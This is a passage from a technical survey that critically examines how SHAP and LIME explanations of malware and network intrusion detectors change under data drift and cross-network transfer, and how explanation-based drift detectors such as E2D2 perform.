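A detector can also miss later samples of a malware family it was trained on. Chow and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each family on its early samples and tested it on later ones. The classifiers caught 100% of the later apps for Revmob, 98.72% for Dnotua, 84% for Dowgin, 51% for Airpush and 37% for Kuguo. The researchers then compared each family's top five features in several months and concluded that explanations change for families that evolve and stay consistent for the rest.

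Airpush's top-five feature lists for months 1 and 31 share one feature, for a Jaccard similarity of 0.11, while those for months 31 and 52 share four, for 0.67. Revmob's lists for months 1 and 31 share only two, for 0.25, even though its detection rate was perfect. Its top two features, both addresses with the name revmob.com, stayed the same, while the three less important ones changed. A monitoring system based on top-five overlap would therefore have flagged the family that the detector handled best. Chow and colleagues also describe Revmob inconsistently. They write that all its apps contain this address but give its frequency among them as about 11%, in which case the address could not explain perfect detection.

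The study's main conclusion, that two families drove most of the decline, is well supported for Dnotua because adding its samples to the training data restored much of the lost performance. The evidence for Airpush comes from which apps the oracle recovered. The study does not calculate each family's share of the decline, and the explanations cover only the five largest families, so the contribution of the many small ones is unclear.

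Dnotua may have affected LAMDA as well. Month 31 falls around January 2017 if the numbering starts after the six training months, and LAMDA's detection scores dropped sharply between 2016 and 2017. Haque and colleagues list Dnotua among the families whose feature sets changed most, notably around 2017 and 2018. This is compatible with the near-perfect detection of later Dnotua apps, because a family can change most of its features and still keep the two or three that a detector needs.

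### The same accuracy from different features

The studies discussed so far used one fixed list of possible features. Real detectors often update theirs, because new apps bring new permissions, API calls and web addresses. Chen, Zhang and colleagues, in *Is It Overkill?* (2023), tested whether this updating matters for detection. They collected about 311,000 Android apps from 2015 to 2021 and retrained a neural network every month on the previous three months of data. One version always used the same 20,000 Drebin features, selected from early 2015 data, while another selected a new set of 20,000 each month.

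Both retrained versions, one with the old features and one with updated features, kept a high F1 throughout, while a third that was never retrained declined. The version with the old features did slightly better in the later years. Updating the features still made little difference when the researchers varied the amount of training data, the number of features and the type of classifier. They found the same on Windows programs from 2017 and 2018. New features did help, however, when a system learned from its own noisy predicted labels.

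In the last three months, the two versions shared only 644 of their 20,000 features. Only about 2,100 of the original 20,000 still appeared in any app. The updated model gave its new features an average weight of 0.0104, compared with 0.0008 for old features that still appeared in apps but had been dropped from the list. So the model relied on the new features, even though they did not make it more accurate.

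Chen, Zhang and colleagues measured F1 and did not compute attributions, but their results limit what explanations could show. An explanation from one version can include any of 19,356 features that the other version lacks. A team that refreshes its feature list could therefore see most of its explanations change while detection stays the same. A team that keeps the old list avoids this, but its stable explanations may be less informative to the analyst. In the researchers' illustrative example, ransomware starts to use a new encryption library. A detector with a fixed list may still catch the ransomware by the number of files it writes, but the detector's explanations cannot include the library.

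This turnover is slower than LAMDA's. About nine tenths of the original features fell out of use over nearly seven years, while in LAMDA 82 of the top 100 features were replaced from one month to the next. The two figures measure different things, but the difference is another reason to suspect that sampling noise accounts for a good part of the LAMDA result.

### Which cause each comparison can identify

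The table lists what each comparison held fixed and what changed. The last column gives the size of the change the researchers reported, or that follows from their figures.

| Comparison | Held fixed | Changed | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haque and colleagues, month to month | List of possible features | Apps, share of malware, sampling, probably the background, possibly the model | About 18 of the top 100 features shared |
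| Ozechi, fixed forest | Model and explainer | Payments | Rank correlation 0.81–0.83 between adjacent windows |
| Ozechi, updated forests | Payments and explainer | Training data and random splits | Old top five 0.72–0.77 times as effective as new |
| Chow and colleagues, original and oracle | Apps and explainer | Training data | Weight of one feature from 0.69 to 41.65 |
| Chen, Zhang and colleagues, old and new features | Apps and type of model | Feature list and weights | 644 of 20,000 features shared; attributions not measured |

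Only two of these comparisons isolate a single cause reasonably well. In the fixed forest, a mild covariate shift in the payments produced small changes in the feature ranking. In the oracle experiment, training on a new malware family replaced nearly the whole explanation for that family at once. The largest reported drift, in LAMDA, has the least identifiable cause. The evidence suggests that explanations can change abruptly when a detector is trained on something new, and it gives much less support to the idea that they decay steadily with time.

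Holding the detector and the app fixed is still not enough with conditional SHAP, which can credit a feature that the detector does not use, as in the earlier library example. Mohseni, Raff and Gaur (2026), in *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?*, prove that a change in the data can even reverse the sign of that credit. Let a detector's output $g(B)$ depend on one feature $B$, and let $R$ be another feature that it ignores. For an app in which $R$ has the value $r$, the attribution of $R$ is

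$$\phi_R = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[g(B) \mid R = r] - \mathbb{E}[g(B)]\bigr)$$

Suppose the detector scores an app 2 if it loads extra code and 0 otherwise, and 10% of all apps load code, so the average score is 0.2. In one year, 30% of the apps with a certain library load code. Their average score is 0.6, and the library gets an attribution of 0.2 towards malware. In a later year, only 2% of the apps with the library load code, so their average score is 0.04 and the library gets an attribution of −0.08, towards benign. An analyst would see the library's attribution switch from malware to benign even though the app and the detector are the same. This reversal cannot happen with interventional SHAP. Mohseni and colleagues conclude that SHAP is a limited diagnostic that requires an explicitly stated data distribution, which is sound advice for any study over time.

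Measuring how the data changed without using a detector also helps. *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* (2026) scores how stable each feature's association with malware or benign apps is between the training data and later data. Features that switch from one class to the other lower the score. If attributions drift while these associations stay stable, the cause is more likely to be the model or the explainer than a change in the malware.

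Alharbi and Syed have published a protocol, so far without results, that would fill several gaps in the LAMDA analysis. They plan to train detectors on 52 weeks of Windows programs from the EMBER2024 dataset, test them on the following 12 weeks, and compare the fidelity and stability of explanations in the first and last test weeks. Each week contains 45,000 programs, half of them malicious in the test set as released, so the share of malware does not change as it does in LAMDA. The protocol includes random attributions as a control and estimates noise by measuring how much the top features vary across at least five training seeds. The test period may be too short to show whether explanations survive drift, because the EMBER2024 paper reports that its own detectors withstand several weeks of it.

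## Intrusion detectors moved to another network

Moving an intrusion detector to another network can abruptly change almost everything about its input. Researchers study such moves through cross-dataset testing. They train a detector on one network's traffic (the source domain). They then compare the unchanged detector's results on held-out traffic from that network with its results on traffic from another network (the target domain).

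### Getting the same features from two networks

Cross-dataset testing requires both datasets to have the same features, and public intrusion datasets usually don't. *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) could not correlate SHAP rankings across its datasets because any two of them shared at most two standard flow feature names.

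Sarhan, Layeghy and Portmann (2021), in *Evaluating Standard Feature Sets Towards Increased Generalisability and Explainability*, extracted the same features from each dataset's recorded packets. They compared 43 features in NetFlow, a widely used industry format for flow records, with 83 from CICFlowMeter, a tool common in research. The choice of tool also determines what counts as one flow. The recordings of the ToN-IoT dataset gave 16.9 million NetFlow flows, 64% of them attacks, but only 5.4 million CICFlowMeter flows, 53% of them attacks.

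A milder test keeps the home network's benign traffic and takes only the attacks from other networks. Apruzzese, Pajola and Conti (2022), in *The Cross-evaluation of Machine Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, found that their detectors missed most of these attacks, with some exceptions. A detector trained on ToN-IoT, which contains no botnet attacks, reached an F1 of 82% on botnet attacks from other networks. Because the benign traffic doesn't change, the false-alarm rate stays the same, so this test cannot show how a detector reacts to unfamiliar benign traffic.

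### Seven detectors on four networks

*On Generalisability of Machine Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2022), by Layeghy and Portmann, was an early study that combined full cross-dataset testing with SHAP. They sampled a million flows from each of four NetFlow datasets and trained seven detectors. The four supervised detectors were a random forest, an Extra Tree model (similar, but with more random splits) and two neural networks. The three trained only on benign traffic were an Isolation Forest and two versions of the one-class SVM, which draws a boundary around normal flows.

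The supervised detectors lost an average of 56.28 percentage points of F1 on networks other than the one they were trained on, and the unsupervised detectors lost 28.33. The table shows the Extra Tree model's F1 in per cent. The last row shows the F1 of a detector that flags every flow, assuming the samples kept each dataset's share of attacks. If that share is $p$, the detector has a recall of 1 and a precision of $p$, so its F1 is $2p/(1+p)$.

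| Trained on | Tested on BoT-IoT | CIC-2018 | ToN-IoT | UNSW-NB15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoT-IoT | 99.82 | 22.32 | 85.50 | 4.90 |
| CIC-2018 | 0.14 | 84.62 | 62.25 | 0.57 |
| ToN-IoT | 24.42 | 44.83 | 77.63 | 0.00 |
| UNSW-NB15 | 94.83 | 17.47 | 73.39 | 91.73 |
| Nothing (flags every flow) | 99.82 | 21.35 | 78.04 | 7.65 |

Layeghy and Portmann emphasise how asymmetric the results are. The model scored 94.83% when moved from UNSW-NB15 to BoT-IoT, but 4.90% in the opposite direction. Much of this asymmetry comes from the metric, because attacks make up 99.64% of the flows in BoT-IoT and only 3.98% in UNSW-NB15. A detector that caught 90% of attacks and flagged 10% of benign flows on both networks would score about 95% on BoT-IoT and 42% on UNSW-NB15. Flagging a random 90% of BoT-IoT flows would also score about 95%, so the 94.83% is no evidence that the model learned anything transferable.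 The 4.90% does show a failure, because flagging every flow in UNSW-NB15 would score higher.

The conclusion that unsupervised detectors generalise better is also doubtful. Their average F1 fell less on unfamiliar networks, from 70.1% to 41.8%, compared with 88.0% to 31.8% for the supervised detectors, but it also started lower. Layeghy and Portmann also tested the unsupervised detectors on balanced data, where flagging every flow gives an F1 of 66.7%, compared with an average of 51.7% on the supervised detectors' data. On unfamiliar networks, both groups therefore did worse on average than if they had flagged every flow.

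### A new SHAP ranking from the same model

To explain the losses, Layeghy and Portmann computed average absolute SHAP values for a neural network trained on BoT-IoT. The PROTOCOL feature ranked first on BoT-IoT flows, with a value of 0.005. On UNSW-NB15 flows, its value rose to 0.008 but it ranked only fifth, and flow duration ranked first with 0.014. They call this a clear indication that the model behaves entirely differently on the second network.

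The model's weights were the same in both tests, but different inputs can change how a fixed model's features rank, as in the invented Android detector whose top feature changed with the mix of apps. Protocol contributed more than before but lost first place because the contributions of four other features rose even more. Layeghy and Portmann do not say what background data they used, and a change in that data could also alter the ranking.

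A fixed model can behave differently, in a weaker sense, when flows from another network reach branches of a tree, or regions of a neural network's input space, that the training data barely covered. A changed ranking is a reason to check for this, but a harmless change in the mix of inputs can also change the ranking.

A changed ranking also cannot show that detection has got worse, because the SHAP values of a trained model do not depend on the true labels. If someone swapped the benign and attack labels in the target data, every attribution would stay the same, but a good detector would become a bad one. The attributions here also describe only small changes in the network's output. If the network outputs probabilities, the leading feature moved them by an average of half a percentage point on BoT-IoT. Such a small effect is plausible for a network that was trained almost entirely on attacks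 and gives nearly every flow a high score.

Layeghy and Portmann also propose a link between SHAP feature importance and how well a detector transfers. Over all 16 combinations of source and target, feature importance varied much more for the Isolation Forest than for the two one-class SVMs. The Isolation Forest also lost more F1, an average of 49.73 points compared with 17.90 and 17.36 for the SVMs. This evidence is thin because the two SVMs are versions of the same method, with in-domain scores within 0.1 points of each other, so the comparison effectively has two cases rather than three. A detector that flags every flow is a counterexample. It would count as transferring perfectly, because its SHAP values are always zero and its F1 on balanced data is always 66.7%.

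Layeghy and Portmann's plots of individual SHAP values are more useful. When the Extra Tree model trained on BoT-IoT classified ToN-IoT flows, only MAX_TTL, the highest time to live among a flow's packets, had any effect. High values pushed the model towards predicting an attack. The sender's operating system sets the starting value and each router subtracts one, so this feature largely reflects the type of machine and its distance. Layeghy and Portmann attribute both the high scores and the failures to such simple rules, which work only while the target network's feature distribution is similar to the training network's.

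The Extra Tree model, the random forest and one of the neural networks also had identical scores on all three targets after training on BoT-IoT. They probably made almost the same decisions, either by applying one crude rule or by flagging nearly everything. Yet MAX_TTL was not the leading feature in the neural network's explanations. Similarly, the two Android detectors discussed earlier labelled every app the same way but had different attributions.

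### Port categories in industrial networks

A shortcut feature predicts the label in one dataset because of how researchers collected the data, not because of attack behaviour. Ports are a common example, since a testbed may launch all its attacks against the same few services. Hakim, Uddin and Anich (2026), in *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks*, tested whether coarser port features avoid this problem. They trained small detectors for industrial devices on Edge-IIoTset, a testbed dataset with 14 types of attack. They then applied the detectors to Gotham 2025, which contains traffic from 104 devices, and WUSTL-IIoT-2021, which comes from an industrial control testbed.

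The three datasets had no raw feature in common, so Hakim and colleagues built a schema of 16 yes-or-no features:

- Eight features give the port category, four for the source port and four for the destination port. The categories are no port, well-known (below 1024), registered (1024 to 49151) and dynamic (49152 and above).
- Four features give the protocol: TCP, UDP, ICMP or other.
- Four features record the TCP flags FIN, SYN, RST and ACK, which mark stages of a connection. WUSTL has no flag data, so these are always zero there.

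They trained a decision tree and three small neural networks (simple feed-forward, convolutional and recurrent). All four had an F1 of about 0.97 on held-out Edge-IIoTset data. The table shows their results on the two target datasets with their natural shares of attacks, 10.6% for Gotham and 7.3% for WUSTL. The percentages of benign traffic flagged follow from the published accuracy and recall.

| Detector | Gotham: attacks flagged | Gotham: benign flagged | Gotham F1 | WUSTL: attacks flagged | WUSTL: benign flagged | WUSTL F1 |
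|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 57% | 56% | 0.180 | 98% | 99% | 0.134 |
| Feed-forward | 58% | 36% | 0.253 | 74% | 99% | 0.104 |
| Convolutional | 46% | 39% | 0.192 | 73% | 98% | 0.102 |
| Recurrent | 61% | 34% | 0.275 | 67% | 99% | 0.093 |
| Flags everything | 100% | 100% | 0.192 | 100% | 100% | 0.136 |

On Gotham, the feed-forward and recurrent networks could still partly distinguish attacks from benign traffic, while the decision tree was no better than chance. On WUSTL, all four models flagged nearly all benign traffic, and the neural networks flagged a smaller share of the attacks than of the benign flows. Hakim and colleagues write that recall was comparatively stable between their two ways of sampling the targets and conclude that the models keep a similar ability to flag attacks. However, high recall is little evidence that a model can distinguish attacks from benign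 traffic when it flags almost everything.

The recurrent network transferred best to Gotham but was less resistant to deliberate evasion than the decision tree and the convolutional network. On 100 altered samples from Edge-IIoTset, it lost 0.88 of its accuracy, while the other two each lost about half as much.

### Balanced and natural class ratios

Hakim and colleagues also scored the detectors on samples they describe as balanced. On these samples, WUSTL looked easier than Gotham for every detector, but it looked harder at natural ratios. The decision tree's F1 on WUSTL was 0.530 in the balanced sample and 0.134 in the natural one. They conclude that the evaluation protocol can change which network appears harder.

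The published scores suggest a simpler reason for the reversal, which is that the samples contain different shares of attacks. Accuracy, precision and recall together determine that share, and here they imply about 37% for the WUSTL sample labelled balanced and 10% for the Gotham one. Neither is balanced, and Gotham's share is almost the same as its natural one. The decision tree flagged about 98% of attacks and 99% of benign flows in both WUSTL samples. Such a detector has an F1 of about 0.53 when 37% of flows are attacks and about 0.13 when 7.3% are.

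Hakim and colleagues are still right that F1 measured on a sample with many attacks is a poor guide to performance in use, where much more benign traffic can trigger false alarms. The percentages of attacks and of benign traffic flagged are a safer way to compare networks, as is the share of malware missed on LAMDA.

### What the source explanations showed

Hakim and colleagues computed SHAP values for the decision tree and the feed-forward neural network on 200 test samples from Edge-IIoTset. The five highest-ranked features were all port categories, and they accounted for 83% of the total attribution for the tree and 73% for the neural network. The tree relied most on "no destination port" and the neural network on "dynamic destination port".

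The study's most informative step was to count how often the tree's leading category occurred in attacks. It appeared in 40.5% of attack traffic in Edge-IIoTset, the source dataset, but in only 0.42% in Gotham and 0.09% in WUSTL. The detectors therefore still depended on ports after four categories replaced the port numbers. The study gives no cross-network scores for detectors that use raw port numbers, so it does not show whether the categories improved transfer.

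It is also unclear why so many attacks had no recorded destination port. ICMP packets have no ports, but only 11.5% of the training traffic was ICMP, and nearly all the rest was TCP, which always has a destination port. The in-domain scores imply that about half of the sample was attack traffic, so attacks without a recorded destination port made up about a fifth of all traffic. ICMP can account for little more than half of these attacks. Missing or misread fields probably account for much of the rest. If so, the tree's main sign of an attack is partly a recording artefact. SHAP can identify this feature but can't explain why the port is missing.

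Hakim and colleagues argue that this dependence alone explains the failure to transfer. The WUSTL results don't support that. If the tree identifies attacks by missing ports and the target's attacks have ports, it should miss those attacks, but it caught 98% of them. Its problem was false alarms, and the frequency of a category among attacks gives no information about false alarms.

The zeros that replace WUSTL's missing TCP flags are another possible cause. Ordinary TCP packets almost always have at least one of the four flags, so the detectors may classify flows with none as abnormal. The flags' low SHAP values do not rule this out, because they were computed on source traffic, where the flags had their usual values. Computing SHAP values on WUSTL's false alarms would be a direct way to investigate this, but the study applies SHAP only to source samples.

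### Recovery with labelled target traffic

Hakim and colleagues split the Gotham sample in half. They updated each detector with 1%, 5%, 10% or 25% of the first half and tested it on the second half.

| Detector | F1 before | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.170 | No gain up to 10%, then 0.638 at 25% |
| Recurrent | not given for this half | 0.585 at 5%, then down to 0.429 at 25% |
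| Feed-forward | 0.264 | Slow rise to 0.289 at 25% |
| Convolutional | not given for this half | No gain at any size |

They conclude that recovery depends on the architecture, but acknowledge that they updated the decision tree differently from the networks. They retrained the tree on all the original data plus the new samples, while the networks got only the new samples. New samples made up about 1.4% of the tree's training data at 5% and 6.6% at 25%, which may be why it improved so late. The recurrent and convolutional networks received the same update, so the difference between them is better evidence for the conclusion. However, the convolutional network's F1 on Gotham varied considerably between training runs even before any update (mean 0.277, standard deviation 0.106).

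Getting the required labels is also a practical obstacle. The 5% step used 2,961 labelled samples. If the share of attacks was the same as in the whole sample, only about 300 of these were attacks, and someone on the target network would have to find and confirm them. Hakim and colleagues did not explain the updated detectors, so it is unknown whether the recovered tree learned attack behaviour or just the port categories of Gotham's attacks.

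### Finding a shortcut before deployment

The industrial study's most useful result for a developer needed no target labels. SHAP values computed on source data showed, before any cross-network test, that both detectors depended on port categories. A developer could then have counted those categories in unlabelled traffic from the new network to see whether they were as common there. This check works only if the explanation is faithful to the model.

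In *In Search of netUnicorn*, Beltiukov, Gupta and colleagues (2023) use explanations to decide what new training data to collect. After training a detector, they extract a decision tree that approximates it and look for suspicious rules. When they find one, they collect traffic designed to break the link between that feature and the label, then retrain the detector. Their explanations revealed shortcuts based on time to live and TCP window size, which the new data removed. They regard findings from SHAP and from LIME, which fits a simple model to the detector's outputs around one input, as necessary but not sufficient to establish a shortcut.

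A classifier can score well on a test within one network by relying on a shortcut. Roy and Minu (2026), in *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection*, examined CyberFlowIoT-GICAP, a collection of 3.6 million flows whose creators recorded each type of attack in its own time window. They put whole recording sessions into either the training or the test data, which is stricter than splitting flows at random. LightGBM trained on traffic behaviour had a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for attacks and benign traffic) of 92.58%. Adding timestamps raised it to 99.28%, because the test sessions came from the same time windows as the training sessions. These timestamps would be useless on any later date. A developer who saw them at the top of an attribution could find the fault without testing on a second network.

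The same dataset shows that a detector may not rely on a shortcut even when one is available. Excluding one attack type that intercepts other machines' traffic, a single machine sent 99.5% of the attack flows, so its address could serve as a shortcut. Yet removing addresses and other host identifiers only lowered LightGBM's macro-F1 from 88.36% to 88.07%. Removing ports and application data as well raised it to 92.58%, and the other three detectors also improved. The size of this gain is uncertain because the standard deviations were six to eight points over three runs.

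Dropping these features also reduced recall for DNS beaconing, in which an infected machine contacts its controller through domain-name lookups, from 27.78% to zero. The same kind of information can evidently be a shortcut for one attack and useful evidence for another. *Bias in the Shadows* (2026) similarly concludes that, in encrypted traffic, the server name a client sends when it opens a connection is a valid way to identify an app but a fragile sign of malware, because attackers can change it.

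Explanations can therefore suggest which features to remove, but removing them may not help much. In *SHAP-Guided Feature Selection for Cross-Dataset Generalization in Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Kılıç and Şengül (2026) trained detectors on CICIDS2017 and applied them to its successor, CSE-CIC-IDS2018, with eight traffic classes. The random forest's macro-F1 fell from about 0.90 to 0.127. Keeping only features with high SHAP values raised it to 0.166, and removing ports as well raised it to 0.207. XGBoost's macro-F1 fell to 0.119 and did not improve significantly. With about 83% of the traffic benign, labelling every flow as benign would give a macro-F1 of roughly 0.11, so even the best of these detectors recovered little of the lost performance.

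Kılıç and Şengül also found that about 400 source flows gave nearly the same top 20 features as 10,000. Even a ranking this stable can poorly predict which features will work on another network.

### Stable features without stable accuracy

Guerra-Manzanares and Huang (2026), in *Exploring Robust Intrusion Detection*, provide evidence that a detector can fail on another network while its most important features stay largely the same, which makes changed attributions a less reliable sign of failed transfer. They applied three feature-extraction tools to four datasets, removed addresses, ports and timestamps, and trained four types of detector. In-domain accuracy was around 0.9 for two of the tools. On other networks, accuracy centred on about 0.5, and most detectors flagged far too much benign traffic. Yet for each tool, two of the three features with the highest SHAP values were the same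 in-domain and on other networks, although their order and values changed.

For Zeek, one of the tools, the leading feature in both settings was the connection state, which records how far a connection progressed. Its average attribution was higher on other networks (0.203), and Guerra-Manzanares and Huang conclude that session behaviour generalises well. But a high attribution on the target network shows only that the detector still relies on the feature there, and that reliance may be misplaced. In their comparison of detector types, Zeek's features transferred notably worse than those of the other two tools. The SHAP analysis also covers only one type of detector, k-nearest neighbours, and averages over several pairs of networks, which can hide large changes in any one pair.

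A perfectly repeatable explanation may also depend on flows that could never occur. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary LIME with a version whose queries follow network rules, such as no TCP flags on non-TCP flows. In six of twelve combinations of detector and dataset, ordinary LIME selected the same top features in every run. In those six, the top features selected by the rule-following version had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.575 between runs. A score for how well LIME matched the model changed sign in five of the twelve combinations. Because the new version both repairs its queries and samples them differently, the comparison does not show how much of the difference came from impossible flows.

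## Using explanations to detect and describe drift

A security team can compute attributions immediately, while confirmed labels may take weeks to arrive. Several researchers use changes in attributions as an early warning of distribution shift, although attributions alone cannot show whether a detector still works. Others try to explain the shift itself by showing an analyst how the new data differ from the old.

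An alarm based on attributions should ignore changes that do not affect the model. Mougan and colleagues tested this with boosted trees trained to predict the product of two features. In 50,000 test samples, they raised a third feature, unrelated to the target, by one standard deviation. A statistical test on that feature's values detected the shift, while tests on the predictions and the SHAP values did not. In the same way, a router upgrade that changes the time to live of every packet should cause no alarm if the detector ignores time to live. (Conditional SHAP, which can credit unused features, weakens this guarantee.)

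### The Explanation Shift detector

Mougan and colleagues turn the comparison of old and new attributions into a classification problem:

1. Train the detector on labelled data from the old period and set some of that data aside.
2. Compute SHAP values for the set-aside samples and for the new, unlabelled samples, using the same model and explainer.
3. Mark the old SHAP vectors 0 and the new ones 1. Train a second classifier, here a logistic regression, on half of them to tell old from new.
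4. Test this classifier on the other half. Its AUC is the probability that it gives a random new vector a higher score than a random old one. An AUC of 0.5 means that it cannot tell them apart, and 1 means that it separates them perfectly.
5. If the AUC is clearly above 0.5, read the classifier's coefficients to see which features' attributions have changed.

Held-out samples matter because a model may fit its training samples unusually closely. Explanations of the training samples could then differ from those of new samples even if the data has not shifted.

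A hypothetical malware detector shows how this method can find a shift that other tests miss. The detector gives an app one point if it both loads extra code and sends text messages, and another if it both reads contacts and records sound. Each of the four features occurs in half of all apps, and the two pairs are independent of each other. In the old data, code loading and text messaging always occur together, while reading contacts and recording sound are independent. In the new data, this is reversed.

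Testing the features one at a time does not detect the drift, because each feature still occurs in half of the apps. Testing the output does not detect it either, because in both periods three eighths of the apps score 0, half score 1 and one eighth score 2. But with the old apps as background, the average interventional SHAP value falls from 0 to −0.125 for code loading and text messaging, and rises from 0 to 0.125 for the other two features. A logistic regression can use these differences to separate the SHAP vectors of old apps from those of new apps, but it would fail on the raw features because their averages have not changed.

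Mougan and colleagues ran a similar experiment with the target $x_1x_2 + x_3$, where all three features have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. They gradually increased the correlation between $x_1$ and $x_2$. The classifier trained on SHAP values was more sensitive to this shift than one trained on the model's predictions, probably because the predictions also include unrelated variation from $x_3$. For a model that has learned the target exactly, a correlation of 0.2 raises the average of $x_1x_2$ by 0.2 of its standard deviation, but raises the average prediction by only 0.14 of its standard deviation. The SHAP-based classifier's coefficients also correctly identified the features involved in the shift, as they were clearly nonzero for $x_1$ and $x_2$ and near zero for $x_3$.

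Mougan and colleagues conclude that explanations are more sensitive to shift than both inputs and outputs. This is plausible for outputs, because the SHAP values add up to the prediction (minus the base value) and so contain all the information in it. But it cannot hold in general for inputs, because the explainer computes SHAP values from them, so identical input distributions always give identical distributions of explanations. A flexible enough classifier with enough raw data can therefore find any shift that SHAP values reveal. In their own comparison, a classifier trained on raw inputs also detected the change in correlation, but it raised an alarm over the unused feature too. Explanations are useful because they filter out irrelevant changes and allow a simple classifier to find the relevant ones.

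On real data, they trained a model to predict which Californians had a commute of more than 20 minutes in 2014 and applied it to every US state and Puerto Rico in 2018. The detector found the smallest shift for California and the largest for Puerto Rico, where citizenship status contributed most to the shift. They did not test the detector on security data. They acknowledge that, without labels, it cannot detect a change in P(Y|X) alone or predict a loss of accuracy.

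### E2D2's drift score

*E2D2* (Nugraha and Bauschert, 2026) applies the idea to a continuous stream of network traffic. Its detectors are autoencoders, neural networks that compress each flow and reconstruct it. Because they are trained only on benign traffic, they reconstruct unfamiliar flows poorly, so the reconstruction error serves as the anomaly score. E2D2 attributes this score to 20 traffic features with Integrated Gradients or one of three other gradient methods, then rescales each feature's attributions by how much they normally vary.

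E2D2 processes the stream in windows of 500 flows, each starting 250 flows after the last. For every window $t$ it computes the median attribution $\mu_t[j]$ of each feature $j$. The first five windows supply a reference median $\mu_0[j]$ and a reference spread $m_0[j]$, the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the values from their own median. The standardised shift is

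$$z_t[j] = \frac{\mu_t[j]-\mu_0[j]}{\max(m_0[j],\,0.05)}$$

The minimum of 0.05 stops tiny changes from looking enormous when a feature's attributions hardly vary, and E2D2 also limits $z$ to values between −10 and 10. The drift score is either the average size of the five largest shifts or the single largest shift. A window raises an alarm if its score exceeds

$$\theta = \text{median}(\text{reference scores}) + 2\,\text{MAD}(\text{reference scores})$$

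Suppose packet rate has a reference median of 0.2 and a spread of 0.1. A new median of 0.5 gives a shift of 3. If the next four largest shifts are 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 in size, the new window's score is the average of the five, 1.4. If the reference windows scored 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, their median is 0.8 and their MAD is 0.1, so the threshold is 1.0 and the new window raises an alarm. An optional filter multiplies the threshold by 1.25 and requires three consecutive windows above it before raising an alarm.

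Nugraha and Bauschert tested 48 configurations on five traffic datasets, each with four kinds of drift. The table compares the configuration that had the best F1 score to four other methods. PCA-CD reduces the raw features to a few combined dimensions and checks those for changes. The SHAP method measures how far SHAP vectors have moved, taking their usual variation into account. KL divergence measures the difference between two distributions, and ADWIN checks a single signal for changes over time. AUC here measures how well the drift score separates windows with drift from windows without it, across all thresholds.

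| Method | F1 | AUC | False alarms per 100 non-drift windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2D2, unfiltered | 0.802 | 0.857 | 45.3 |
| E2D2, filtered | 0.848 | 0.857 | 29.6 |
| SHAP distance | 0.810 | 0.895 | 29.7 |
| PCA-CD | 0.868 | 0.951 | 25.1 |
| KL divergence | 0.801 | 0.929 | 23.3 |
| ADWIN | 0.706 | 0.869 | 53.7 |

Nugraha and Bauschert call E2D2 competitive because its filtered F1 is only 0.020 below that of PCA-CD. But the comparison favours E2D2, because they chose its configuration and filter on the same streams they used for the comparison, and they report no filtered results for the other methods. E2D2's AUC, which the filter does not affect, is the lowest of the five methods. The F1 scores also look better than they are, because drift covers roughly the second half of each stream. A method that raised an alarm in every window would have an F1 of about 0.67, whereas E2D2's default configuration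 averaged only 0.587 on the CICIoT2023 dataset.

The false alarms would be a serious problem in practice. A network with a million ordinary flows a day produces 4,000 windows, and a rate of 29.6 per 100 would falsely flag about 1,200 of them. The threshold may be part of the cause. If drift scores followed a normal distribution, only about 9% of ordinary windows would be more than two MADs above the median, compared with 45% in the unfiltered results. E2D2 uses the same five windows to build the reference and to set the threshold. These windows are naturally close to a reference made from them, so their scores, and therefore the threshold, are probably too low.

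### Is explanation space more sensitive?

These results count against the claim that explanations reveal drift better than raw data, but the experiment hardly tested the situation in which explanations should help. Most of the drift was synthetic. In one scenario, Nugraha and Bauschert gradually doubled the values of five randomly chosen features. In another, they suddenly shifted five features with Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1.5, even though they had scaled benign values to between 0 and 1. In a third, they added weaker noise to attack flows. Such changes are easy to find in the raw features because the researchers altered those features directly.

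Nugraha and Bauschert also selected the 20 features before the experiment as the most informative ones, so PCA-CD had little opportunity to raise false alarms over irrelevant features. Explanations may have less of an advantage here with autoencoders anyway, because autoencoders try to reconstruct every feature, so every feature can affect the anomaly score. E2D2 also compares the median of each feature separately, which loses some of the joint information that the Explanation Shift detector uses. A more informative test would include naturally occurring drift, which Nugraha and Bauschert leave to future work, and harmless changes in features that the detector barely uses.

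Only the fourth scenario introduced real data, by replacing 30% of the later flows with attacks. E2D2 detected this change, but a drift alarm could mean either that attacks are under way or that normal traffic has changed. If a team responded by retraining the autoencoder on the latest traffic, the autoencoder would learn to treat the attacks as normal.

E2D2's average F1 depended more on which flows it summarised than on which attribution method it used. The choice between all flows in a window, only those with low anomaly scores and only those with high scores changed the average F1 by up to 0.130, compared with 0.020 for the choice of attribution method. Summarising only the high-scoring flows gave the lowest average F1. These flows are above the 95th percentile of the reference scores, so an ordinary window has only about 25 of them and their median is noisy.

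For each alarm, E2D2 lists the smallest set of features that accounts for at least 80% of the total shift. The lists contained one or two features on average and accounted for 88% to 93% of the shift. This coverage is not evidence that the features are correct, because the selection rule guarantees at least 80%. A better test is to compare the lists with the features the researchers altered. The last two columns of the table are based on the assumption that each list has one or two features and that five of the 20 features were altered.

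| Scenario | Features listed | Jaccard similarity | Expected by chance | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual doubling | 1.4 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| Noise on attacks | 1.6 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.32 |
| Sudden benign change | 2.0 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.40 |

Nugraha and Bauschert attribute the low similarities to the lists being too short to match all five altered features. This explains the result for gradual doubling well, since those lists were nearly as accurate as their length allowed. But for noise on attacks, the similarity is not much better than chance, so an analyst using the lists would often investigate unaltered features.

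### Asking for labels only after an alarm

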